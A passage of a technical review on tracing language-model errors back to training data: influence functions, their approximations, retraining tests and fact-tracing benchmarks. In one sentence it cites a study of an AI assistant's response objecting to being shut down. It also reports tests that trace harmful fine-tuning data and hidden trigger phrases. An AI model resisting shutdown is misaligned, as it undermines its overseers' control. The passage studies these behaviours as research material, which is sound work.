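| Content words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |

The first column of results shows the best of eleven methods for each model and form of question. These methods compare overlapping runs of words or vectors from general-purpose embedding models, and they do not include BM25. SteerFuse combines one such comparison with information from inside the model that gave the answer, but nearly all the gain from combining them came from the text comparison. ScoringModel is a small network that Li and colleagues trained on responses with known sources, using the anti-documents as examples to rank low. They tested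 it on articles not used in its training.

Ordinary similarity did much worse at ranking a valid source first. For plain questions to Qwen3-8B, one of the two largest models, the best ordinary method had a valid source in the top ten 43% of the time but in first place only 12.5% of the time. For ScoringModel, the figures were 78% and 59.5%. A method can therefore do much better than plain resemblance, at least in a collection of this size and with thousands of labelled examples to learn from. Neither condition holds for a developer with 11 billion chunks and no labels.

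The results also apply more to true answers than to false ones, because the benchmark fixes the correct source for each question, whatever the model replies. The anti-documents were part of the training text, so a model could learn a false birthplace from one that had changed the fact. A method that ranked this anti-document first would have found the likely origin of the error, but the benchmark would count it as a failure.

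Li and colleagues didn't remove any article from the training data and retrain a model to see whether its answer changed. Because several versions of an article state the same facts, removing one version might have changed little. The researchers describe a high rank as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim", and intend the scores to help human auditors.

### Causal words without training data

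Some research on false answers uses causal language although it doesn't examine the model's training data. *HART* (Liang, 2026) describes a system for "causal tracing" of hallucinations. The system takes a false passage from a model's output, labels the type of error and the "error mechanism" behind it, and retrieves evidence about the facts. Language models drafted the labels in its dataset, and people revised them. The evidence comes from Wikipedia and official websites, where ChatGPT 5.1 selected the passages that best addressed each error.

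HART seems to work well as a fact-checking tool. On errors by Qwen2.5-7B, its first result matched the selected evidence 80% of the time, compared with 11% for BM25. But for the Halden error, the ideal result would be a page that gives Graz, which shows that "Vienna" is wrong. Training on that page would probably have made "Vienna" less likely, so the page is unlikely to have caused the error.

The five mechanism labels, which include "entity mismatch", "reasoning failure" and "fabrication heuristic", don't establish a cause either, because they are based on the text of the errors and not on experiments with the models. The classifier that predicts them was right 83% of the time on validation data, but about 84% of the errors from each of the two models are labeled "fabrication heuristic", so a program that always chose that label should do about as well.

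*From Detection to Diagnosis* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Hallucination Diagnosis Task" in which a model must detect an error, locate it, give a "causal explanation" and correct it. Errors here are departures from a source text supplied with the question. An explanation would be, for example, that the answer has Vienna where the source has Graz. This describes the mistake but doesn't explain why the model made it.

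Their training examples have the same limit. An automated pipeline produced 18,453 of them from Wikipedia, about a third with errors. The pipeline planted some of these errors itself, for example by changing a red rose to a pink one, so those examples contain no information about how a language model comes to make an error. Neither the evaluation nor the training reward measured whether the explanations were right. On 285 faulty summaries, the resulting 4-billion-parameter model detected 92% of the errors, and the evaluation also scored how well it located and corrected them. The reward covered the verdict, the location and the format of the report.

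### A page the model never saw

Suppose that a month after the model's training ended, a newspaper prints a profile of Halden that matches a page in the training data word for word. Because the texts are identical, BM25 gives them the same score and an embedding model gives them the same vector. Both methods therefore rate them as equally similar to the answer "Vienna", even though only the page in the training data can have affected the model.

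OLMoTrace and Steerling-8B would never return the newspaper profile, because their developers built the indexes from training data alone. The evidence that the model trained on a returned page is therefore the developer's record of the data, not the similarity score. Guide Labs' formula searches with the model's own encoder, and training on a page changes the parameters that produce the vectors, so training could in principle have a small effect on the scores. The formula does not separate that effect from ordinary similarity of meaning.

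All nine models trained on every FakeWiki article. If Li and colleagues had withheld half of the articles, they could have measured the problem by counting how often each method's top ten included an article the model had not trained on. Methods that use the question as well as the answer would probably have included such articles often, because a question about an invented subject usually names it.

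The same problem applies to pages the model did train on. If a developer removed all three pages that give Vienna as Halden's birthplace, retrained the model and got "Vienna" again in the same words, a BM25 search of the original data would rank those three pages the same as before.

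## Influence functions: what they estimate and how reliably

An influence function estimates how a model's trained parameters, and therefore its answer, would shift if a page counted for slightly more or less in training. A search for similar text does not estimate this effect. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and researchers have applied them to deep learning since 2017.

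### Deriving the formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over *N* pages,

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

Here L(zᵢ, θ) is the loss on page zᵢ. The gradient of a loss gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. At θ* the gradient of *J* is zero, so no small adjustment to the parameters would lower the average loss.

Now give one page *z* a little extra weight ε. Training minimises J(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead, and the minimum moves slightly to θ* + Δ, where the total gradient is zero again:

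∇J(θ* + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ* + Δ) = 0.

For a small shift, ∇J(θ* + Δ) is approximately HΔ. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction around θ*. The page's own gradient hardly changes over such a short distance. Solving for the shift gives

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ*).

The same push therefore moves the parameters further in directions where the loss surface is shallow than in directions where it is steep.

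An investigator cares about the effect on a query, in this case the loss f(θ) on "Vienna" as the answer to the Halden question. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of *f* gives the change in *f*. Removing the page takes away its whole weight of 1/N, so ε = −1/N and the minus signs cancel:

score(z) = (1/N) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

The score estimates how much the loss on "Vienna" would rise without the page. A positive score means the page pushed the model towards Vienna, just as a positive counterfactual effect does. Many studies instead score the addition of a page, which reverses the sign, so the pages that most support the answer have the most negative scores. Anyone comparing rankings from two tools has to check the sign first. For the contrast between Vienna and Graz, *f* is the loss on "Vienna" minus the loss on "Graz".

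### Five numbers and their mean

We can check an influence estimate by hand on a model with one parameter, θ. If we fit θ to the numbers 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, with a loss of ½(θ − x)² on each number *x*, the best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on a 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated shift from removing one 10 is therefore (1/5) × 1 × (−6) = −1.2. The mean of the remaining four numbers is 2.5, so the true shift is −1.5.

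For the last step of the derivation, take 10 as the query. Its loss starts at ½(4 − 10)² = 18.

| Numbers removed | Estimated shift in the mean | True shift | Estimated change in the query's loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | −4.8 | −5.5 |
| One 10 | −1.2 | −1.5 | +7.2 | +10.1 |
| Both 10s | −2.4 | −4.0 | +14.4 | +32.0 |

The estimates have the right signs and rank the 10s above the 0s, but they are too small because they use the curvature of the loss with all five numbers, and removing numbers reduces that curvature. Removing *k* of the *N* numbers actually shifts the mean by *N*/(*N* − *k*) times the estimate, which is 1.25 times for one number and 1.67 times for two.

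The influence estimate for a group is always the sum of the estimates for its members, but the true effects don't add up this way. Removing either 10 alone shifts the mean by −1.5, which sums to −3 for the pair, but removing both shifts it by −4. Even if the estimate for each number were perfect, their sum would underestimate the effect of removing both.

With a million numbers, the estimate for removing two would be off by only a few parts in a million. The error may be larger for a language model, even with its enormous training set, because the three Vienna pages may be nearly all the data on Halden's birthplace, much as the two 10s are the only numbers above zero.

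### Assumptions that language models break

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the model has reached a minimum of the training loss. Developers usually stop earlier, because further training costs money and can make the model worse on new text. If a developer then removes a page and trains the model further, the model changes because of both the missing page and the extra training.

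The formula also divides by the curvature. A large network has so many parameters that many different settings can fit its training data equally well. The loss surface is therefore flat in some directions, which makes the division impossible. It may curve downwards in others, which means θ* is not a minimum. Even without these problems, the Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store or invert.

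The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small changes to the training data. Adding or removing one page among billions is a small change in most respects, but adding or removing a large group of pages is not.

The formula also cannot separate one stage of training from the next, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out. The formula treats the final parameters as the best fit to all the data together, although fine-tuning may have partly overwritten what the model learned from a page in pre-training. This matters for the Halden error if pages from pre-training suggested Vienna and fine-tuning taught the model to answer without hesitation.

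### What the repaired formula computes

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that influence functions in their original form perform poorly in practice. Researchers usually make two repairs. They replace *H* with the Gauss-Newton Hessian *G*, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs but treats those outputs as changing in straight lines when the parameters change. With the usual losses, *G* never curves downwards. They also add a constant λ, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that no direction is flat:

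score(z) = (1/N) ∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the gradients come from the final parameters θₛ, whether or not these are a minimum.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, showed that the repaired formula answers a different question from the original one. They called its target the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

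(1/N) Σ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

*Dᵢ* is a Bregman divergence, which here measures how far the new model's prediction on page *i* has moved from the old model's. The first term therefore penalises changes to the model's predictions on its training data. The middle term rewards a higher loss on the page in question, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their current values. The repaired formula gives the exact rate of change of this solution at ε = 0, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also explains.

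For Halden, the solution is a model much like the current one but slightly worse at predicting one page. A developer who plans to delete the page needs to know what a model that had never trained on it would answer, and the two models can differ a great deal.

Bae and colleagues measured the difference by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, and comparing the influence estimates with three alternatives. The table gives the correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss for networks that classify handwritten digits. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement.

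| Network | Retrained from the start | Trained further from the final parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The individual figures are rough because there were so few deletions, but the difference between the last column and the other two is too large and consistent to be chance. The estimates did match the results of retraining for logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions.

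Bae and colleagues also tested a small language model and found that the largest part of the mismatch came from stopping training early. When they removed more examples from a digit classifier's training data, the error from the linear approximation rose sharply.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" concludes that influence functions are not inherently fragile, and that the proximal Bregman response is good enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. This defence is reasonable if someone will read the top-ranked examples and judge them. It is weaker for the Halden error, because the claim that deleting a page would correct the answer is about what would happen after retraining. A high score shows that the present model's answer is sensitive to the page. That is a reason to test the page, but it doesn't predict whether retraining without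 it would correct the answer.

### What each practical method replaces

The method that needs the least compute drops the Hessian and multiplies the two gradients directly. Under this measure, called gradient similarity, a page scores highly if a training step on it would make "Vienna" more probable. The method treats the loss as equally curved in every direction. *Steering by Influence* suggests that correcting for curvature favours influence on a specific concept over changes that disturb the model broadly. Without that correction, a page that affects all biographical answers might outrank one that specifically affects answers about Halden.

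TracIn uses several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, instead of only the final model. At each checkpoint it multiplies the gradients and the training step size together, then sums the results across checkpoints. The total estimates the immediate effect of training on a page, but not how later training changes that effect.

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) approximates the network with a simpler model by treating its output as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values. This reduces the problem to a form of logistic regression, for which a standard formula approximates the effect of removing each example. TRAK also compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over a handful of trained models. On an image task and a language task, Park and colleagues found that it could match a method that trains thousands of models,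 with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

EK-FAC uses a compact approximation of the Gauss-Newton Hessian that treats the network's layers as independent. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact block of the matrix has a trillion entries. EK-FAC approximates this block using two matrices with a million entries each, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. It then corrects the estimated curvature along each of the resulting directions.

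Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous record of 300 million. They checked its accuracy against the proximal Bregman response but left open how well that response captures what happens in training. They examined only pre-trained models, one type of layer, and a fraction of the training text. A full search takes a lot of computation because each candidate page needs its own gradient.

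They found that influence was spread over many passages instead of a handful, which makes it less likely that a single page is responsible for a false answer. They also found that a passage had significant influence only if the words related to the prompt came before the words related to the answer. "Vienna was the birthplace of Mira Halden" might therefore have almost no measured influence on the answer to the user's question, although it supports the answer as clearly as "Mira Halden was born in Vienna".

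Unrolling methods follow the training run, so they don't require the model to be at a minimum. As *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains, they differentiate through every training step to capture the effect of reducing an example's weight. With simple gradient descent, an example changes the parameters at the step where it appears. Each later step, of size η, multiplies that change by (I − ηH), so the change fades quickly in directions of high curvature and persists in directions of low curvature.

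An exact calculation needs every intermediate state of the model during training. SOURCE, the method in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids storing them all by dividing the training run into segments and assuming that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one. The paper's experiments used six checkpoints. The segments can match pre-training and fine-tuning, so SOURCE can estimate how much of a pre-training page's effect survives fine-tuning.

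*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does the calculation exactly by working backwards through the training run and reconstructing its states as needed. Each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The method works only if training is smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight only slightly changes the gradient with respect to the example weights. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition and must be adjusted first.

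Bayesian influence functions replace the inverse Hessian with sampling. They draw many sets of parameters near the trained ones and measure whether the losses on the training page and the answer rise and fall together. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the method matches the best classical influence functions and scales better with model size. In conference slides on the same work, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) say the method is limited to models of about 3 billion parameters and to 50 million tokens of text, which is a tiny fraction of a large model's pre-training data.

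The calculation can also run in reverse, starting from the output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model slightly towards its own output and another slightly away from it, then rank training passages by how much the loss on each passage differs between the two copies. When they removed the top 20, 50 or 100 passages for a few outputs and retrained a small model of literary texts, the loss on those outputs rose more than after removals chosen by BM25 or two other methods. But the ranking ignores the sign of the difference, so for the output "Vienna", a page that gives Graz could rank as high as a page that gives Vienna.

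### Poor results on fine-tuned language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested three of the estimates that need less compute: gradient similarity and two methods that approximate the Hessian, LiSSA and DataInf. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters, training only a small set of added weights. For each query, they decided in advance what kind of training example should matter most, such as harmful examples for a harmful response, and counted how often the top-ranked example was of that kind. For comparison, they ranked examples by the similarity of the model's internal representations. The table gives the success rates for Llama 2 in percent.

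| Examples to find | Influence estimates | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 92.5–95.0 | 97.5 |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–7.3 | 97.7 |
| Sentences with the same emotion | 26.7–33.2 | 88.5 |
| The same grammatical transformation | 14.0–39.0 | 100 |
| The same type of arithmetic problem | 98.0–99.0 | 100 |
| The same hidden trigger phrase, one of five | 26.0–42.6 | 100 |

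When harmful examples made up 8% of the data, the influence estimates did worse than picking an example at random, which would have succeeded 8% of the time. On Mistral, the estimates succeeded 10% to 21% of the time. In one case, the model had given instructions for insider trading, and DataInf ranked an example about recycling paper as the most influential.

Most of these tests assume that the influential examples are those of the same kind as the query, which favours methods based on similarity. But a contrasting example labelled "love" may have affected the model's answer about a joyful sentence more than another sentence labelled "joy" did. For the harmful examples, Li and colleagues also have causal evidence. The Llama model complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on benign examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture that included harmful ones. The harmful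 examples were clearly responsible as a group, but the influence estimates failed to identify them.

Li and colleagues propose three causes of failure. One is that damping can overwhelm the curvature. The inverse Hessian then scales every direction by nearly the same amount, and the formula reduces to gradient similarity. This fits the results, since LiSSA scored almost the same as gradient similarity in most of the tests. A second cause is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the scores were unstable from one checkpoint to the next.

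They consider the definition of an influence function the most fundamental problem, because changes in parameters need not match changes in behaviour. Harmful and benign fine-tuning moved the parameters by about the same distance, 0.13, but had very different effects on the model's compliance. This argument is less convincing, because an influence function multiplies the shift in parameters by the gradient of the query's loss, so two shifts of equal length can have quite different scores if their directions differ.

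The study didn't test EK-FAC, SOURCE or an exact method, and it covers only fine-tuning on at most about a thousand examples. It is still strong evidence against trusting the low-compute estimates, particularly when the responsible examples are a small minority. Three pages about an obscure chemist would be far less than 8% of a language model's training data.

### Agreement with retraining

Tests against retraining usually use the linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. Researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain the model without each subset and record the query's loss. They also predict these losses by adding up the influence scores of individual examples, and measure how well the two rankings of the subsets agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

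Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the training examples at a time. For an image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and existing methods scored about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the losses, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were of the wrong order of magnitude.

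These results show that influence functions can predict the results of retraining well when computed exactly, so the poor performance of earlier methods on such tasks owes much to their approximations. However, Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting parameters and the data order, so only removing examples could change the result. TRAK and EK-FAC had to predict the behaviour of this one model, although TRAK is designed to average over several. The fixed setting suits a complaint about one particular model, but a developer who will retrain with a new seed would need an average over several runs.

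A high score is also weak evidence that a method can estimate the joint effect of redundant pages. If a test removes a random 1% of the data, it has a one-in-a-million chance of removing all three Vienna pages. MAGIC could therefore score 0.97 and still badly underestimate their joint effect. Its accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data, because the true response curves away from the linear estimate.

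The computing time is acceptable for a small model. On the image task, one query took about 15 minutes on a single processor. For a large language model, a developer would need several pre-training runs to explain one answer, though the same calculation would score every page in the training data.

SOURCE is a compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation required. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than existing methods in experiments on regression, images and text. Its advantage was greatest where training had not converged or had several stages. The evaluation averaged over repeated training runs, and the largest model had 120 million parameters.

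### From small models to large ones

Retraining experiments are practical only on small models, so their value depends partly on whether training data affects small and large models in the same way. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on the same range of datasets. The small models used 175 times less computation. Across datasets, their test losses correlated highly with those of the large models, though the strength of the correlation depended on the test and on the size of the small model.

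This is encouraging for a developer who wants to choose training data with a cheap model. But the comparison covers average losses over whole mixtures of data, not the effect of one page on one wrong birthplace. A small model may never learn the fact that the large model gets wrong. Grosse and colleagues also found that the most influential passages differed greatly between small and large models. For a response in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the top passages for an 810-million-parameter model merely shared words with the response, while those for the 52-billion-parameter model shared themes such as survival and loneliness.

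### A test with 270 retrained models

In the most extensive recent test, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*) trained five language models with 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences, such as "Craig explored that grocery store" and the ungrammatical "Craig explored that grocery stores". They used EK-FAC to estimate how much each training sentence supported the models' preference for the grammatical version. The measure is contrastive, like comparing the probabilities of "Vienna" and "Graz".

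Dai and colleagues first set aside sentences that contained the phenomenon, as far as hand-written rules could identify them. Then they removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained the model with the same starting parameters and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, or the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest. They tested the models on sentence pairs that were not used in the scoring. In all, they retrained 270 models.

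Removing the influential sentences reduced accuracy more than removing random ones, for every phenomenon and in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences that BM25 ranked highest usually had little effect. On pairs such as "It's herself who Karen criticized" and "It's herself who criticized Karen", accuracy was 55% for the original models, 59% after the BM25 removal, 51% after the random removal and 6% after the removal of the influential sentences.

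The effect was also specific to each phenomenon, so the influential sentences were not just generally useful text. Removing the influential sentences for one phenomenon reduced accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points, and on the others by 0.3.

This is good evidence that EK-FAC can find text that matters for retraining, even though its formal target is the proximal Bregman response. It also shows that influential text need not contain what the model learns from it. But the same method does no better than guessing in Ilyas and Engstrom's test. One plausible reason is that random subsets differ little in their effects, so predicting the differences requires accurate scores for nearly all the examples. Dai and colleagues needed only the top of the ranking to be better than chance, and they averaged each score over hundreds of sentence pairs. Someone investigating one false birthplace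 has only one question, or perhaps a few rewordings, to average over.

The largest losses were mostly on phenomena that the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues note that in those cases the removal may have changed how the models responded to the wording of the test sentences rather than the models' grasp of the grammar. They also caution that the experiment does not show that the scores predict the size of an effect, and that influence functions may miss redundant sentences. Because the study removed 60,000 sentences at once, it cannot show which of them mattered. An investigator with a list that long for the Halden error would know that the cause was probably in it, but not which page to correct.

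## Fact-tracing benchmarks: finding the source of a known fact

Fact tracing means finding the training documents from which a model learned a given fact. Someone who wants to correct a birthplace, for example, needs a handful of documents rather than 60,000 sentences. Benchmarks use facts whose sources the researchers already know, and measure how near the top a method ranks those sources.

Suppose four pages in the training data say that Halden was born in Graz, and a method's top ten results include two of them, in fourth and seventh place. Recall at 10 is the share of true sources that appear in the top ten, here 50%. Precision at 10 is the share of the top ten results that are true sources, here 20%. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first true source, here 1/4, and benchmarks average it over all their questions.

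These scores depend on what counts as a true source. Most benchmarks label a page as a source if it states the fact, because anyone can check that by reading the page, whereas showing that the page caused the model to learn the fact requires retraining.

### Teaching a model facts from known text

FTRACE, introduced by Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, was the first quantitative benchmark of this kind. They wanted to find the examples that caused a particular prediction, so they had a model learn facts at a known time from known text. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a pretrained language model, on about 1.56 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, each with a name blanked out for the model to fill in. They kept only the facts for which the right answer was not among the model's top three guesses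 before fine-tuning but was its top guess afterwards. The sentences that express such a fact count as its sources.

Akyürek and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this design. When a model gives the right answer a 10% probability, it is unclear whether it has already learned the fact. A model can also infer a fact from a sentence that doesn't state it, for example by learning that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that says he was born in Honolulu. In addition, mT5's original training data included all of Wikipedia, so the supposedly new facts were not entirely new.

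BM25 ranked the true sources higher than TracIn or similarity between the model's internal representations did. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.78, against 0.62 for TracIn and 0.64 for representation similarity. BM25 did best even though each method ranked only the true sources and up to 300 other examples, a limit that saved computation but made the task easier for the two methods that use the model.

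TracIn's score of 0.62 came from checkpoints saved before fine-tuning. It scored only 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning, when the model was learning these facts. Rankings from the earlier checkpoints can't reflect how fine-tuning taught the model these facts, so the higher score probably measures some form of resemblance.

The order of the methods reversed on a second dataset of invented facts, such as "entity-3300 was written in entity-CMXCVII". The model could not have learned these facts from earlier text, and Akyürek and colleagues varied the names and wording so that questions shared fewer words with their sources. True sources made up 99.5% of TracIn's top ten results, compared with 52% of BM25's. The researchers attribute TracIn's weakness on real facts to saturation, meaning that when a model already predicts an answer well, there is almost no gradient left to compare.

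Later benchmarks have not settled which kind of method is better. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* reports that BM25 did worse than gradient-based methods in *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), another data attribution benchmark.

### Supporting text and influential text

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues moved the task from fine-tuning to pre-training in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and searched every passage with a method they call TrackStar.

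TrackStar is gradient similarity with several corrections. It scales down parameters whose gradients are usually large and compresses each passage's gradient to about 65,000 numbers. It also gives less weight to whatever the test questions have in common, so that a passage doesn't rank highly just for resembling "is located in the following country". Finally, it gives every gradient the same length. Without the last two corrections, long and irrelevant passages tended to rank highest, and the top ten included a passage stating the fact for only 1.5% of facts.

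Chang and colleagues scored each method in two ways on about 5,400 facts. First, they checked whether any of the method's top ten results stated the fact, using annotations for Wikipedia sentences and a second language model for C4 passages. Second, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

| Method | Facts with a supporting result in the top ten, Wikipedia / C4 | Average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points, Wikipedia / C4 |
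|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 77% / 85% | 0.41 / 0.83 |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 79% / 83% | 0.31 / 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 50% / 52% | 0.90 / 2.11 |
| The annotated supporting sentences | 100% / not available | 0.52 / not available |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding text that states a fact, but training on TrackStar's results raised the answer's probability more than twice as much. Even training on sentences that annotators had marked as stating the fact had less effect than training on TrackStar's results. The text that supports an answer is therefore often not the text that the finished model is most sensitive to.

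This second measure suits TrackStar, because the product of two gradients estimates what one training step would do. But it gives little evidence of what the model originally learned from a passage. If a passage taught the model a fact thoroughly, one more step on it may change almost nothing, even though a model that had never trained on it might get the fact wrong. Chang and colleagues used the extra step because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model without each passage was impractical.

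The experiment also shows that results from a small pool of candidates can be misleading. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact's sources were mixed with 300 other sentences, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. A method that can find Halden's page among a few hundred others may therefore be useless on a whole training set.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2025) also found it hard to locate supporting text with gradients. They used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases, so an investigator who read only the first ten would often have missed them.

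### Repetition and distractors

FTRACE's real and invented facts differ in several ways at once, as do FTRACE and DATE-LM, so the conflicting results have no single clear explanation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* describes CATT (Controlled Attribution Benchmark), an October 2026 benchmark that changes one property at a time. CATT uses Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on invented facts.

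In its main task, the model learns functions that each return one fixed value. The researchers added new tokens to the model's vocabulary for the functions' names and values, so the model couldn't have learned in pre-training which value belongs to which function. Another language model wrote the training documents in seven styles, including tutorials and cheat sheets. A test question such as "The output of f2(67) is" uses a phrase and a range of numbers that never occur in those documents, so the model can't answer by completing a memorised sentence.

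Each fact had 1 to 50 documents. In some versions the training data also included one distractor per document, a single line in exactly the form of the question but about another function. In the Halden example, a distractor would be a page that says "The chemist Clara Voss was born in Graz". It shares the form of the question and the answer, but doesn't say where Halden was born.

The score is recall at *N*, where *N* is the number of documents that state the fact, so a perfect method scores 1 and a random ranking scores about 0.02. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. With distractors, TRAK scored nearly zero regardless of the number of documents, and EK-FAC's average fell from 0.59 to 0.06. Increasing the number of facts from 25 to 50 made much less difference.

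BM25 scored 1.00 without distractors and 0.96 on average with them, because each function has a unique name that appears in all its documents. Halden's name would help BM25 in the same way, unless many pages mentioned her or the relevant page called her only "the chemist".

Counting the distractors as wrong results is reasonable. A line in the form of the question could help the model answer it, but the models trained without distractors answered correctly at least as often in nearly every version, so the distractors weren't necessary. When 50 documents teach the same value, even perfect estimates of their leave-one-out effects would be tiny, so some of the decline may reflect a real property of redundant data. Redundancy can't explain all of it, because a different way of combining the same gradients recovered nearly all the documents.

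### Why memorised facts nearly vanish from the score

The cause lies in the loss that models usually train on, called cross-entropy. For a token that the model predicts with probability *p*, this loss is −ln p. Now compare it with the negative log-odds, −ln(p / (1 − p)). The derivative of the first with respect to *p* is −1/p, and that of the second is −1/(p(1 − p)). It follows that

gradient of −ln p = (1 − p) × gradient of −ln(p / (1 − p)).

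The two gradients point in the same direction, but the cross-entropy gradient is scaled down by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. The factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

Suppose a model has learned Mira Halden's birthplace from a page that says "Mira Halden was born in Graz and kept a tortoise called Otto". If the model gives "Graz" a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient for that word is only 1% as large as the gradient of its log-odds. For "Otto", with a probability of 0.02, the figure is 98%. The better the model has learned the fact from the page, the less the word that states it contributes to the page's score.

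TRAK also multiplies each whole document's score by one minus the document's average token probability. In CATT this weight was about 0.007 to 0.009 for the memorised source documents and about 0.17 to 0.20 for the distractors, which contain random numbers that the model couldn't predict. This weight alone therefore favoured the distractors by a factor of roughly twenty to thirty.

Averaging makes the problem worse. A source document in CATT has around 240 tokens, and only a few of them state the function's value, so most of the score comes from words unrelated to the question. A distractor has about twelve tokens, and the answer makes up a much larger share of them.

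For the repair, the researchers replaced the cross-entropy gradients of the training documents with log-odds gradients, and scored each document by averaging the scores of its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all its tokens. The table gives average recall for two methods. The third task consists of invented rules for sorting objects, such as sending luggage with a red strap to a particular queue.

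| Method and task | Original | Ten best tokens only | Log-odds only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, functions with distractors | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Gradient similarity, functions | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient similarity, functions with distractors | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
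| Gradient similarity, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The repair added an average of between 35 and 72 percentage points of recall for the six methods that can score individual tokens and originally use cross-entropy. It hardly helped the standard version of TRAK, which compresses the gradient of a whole document and so has no scores for single tokens. TrackStar recovered on the functions but reached only 0.13 when there were distractors. On the sorting rules, every repaired method scored far below BM25's 1.00.

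These results are strong evidence that the usual scores obscure information the gradients contain about a fact's sources. But a repaired score no longer estimates the effect of removing a document from the training data, because the derivation of influence functions requires the gradient of the training loss. Better recall of documents that state a fact therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of the effect of removing them.

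### Removing the sources and training again

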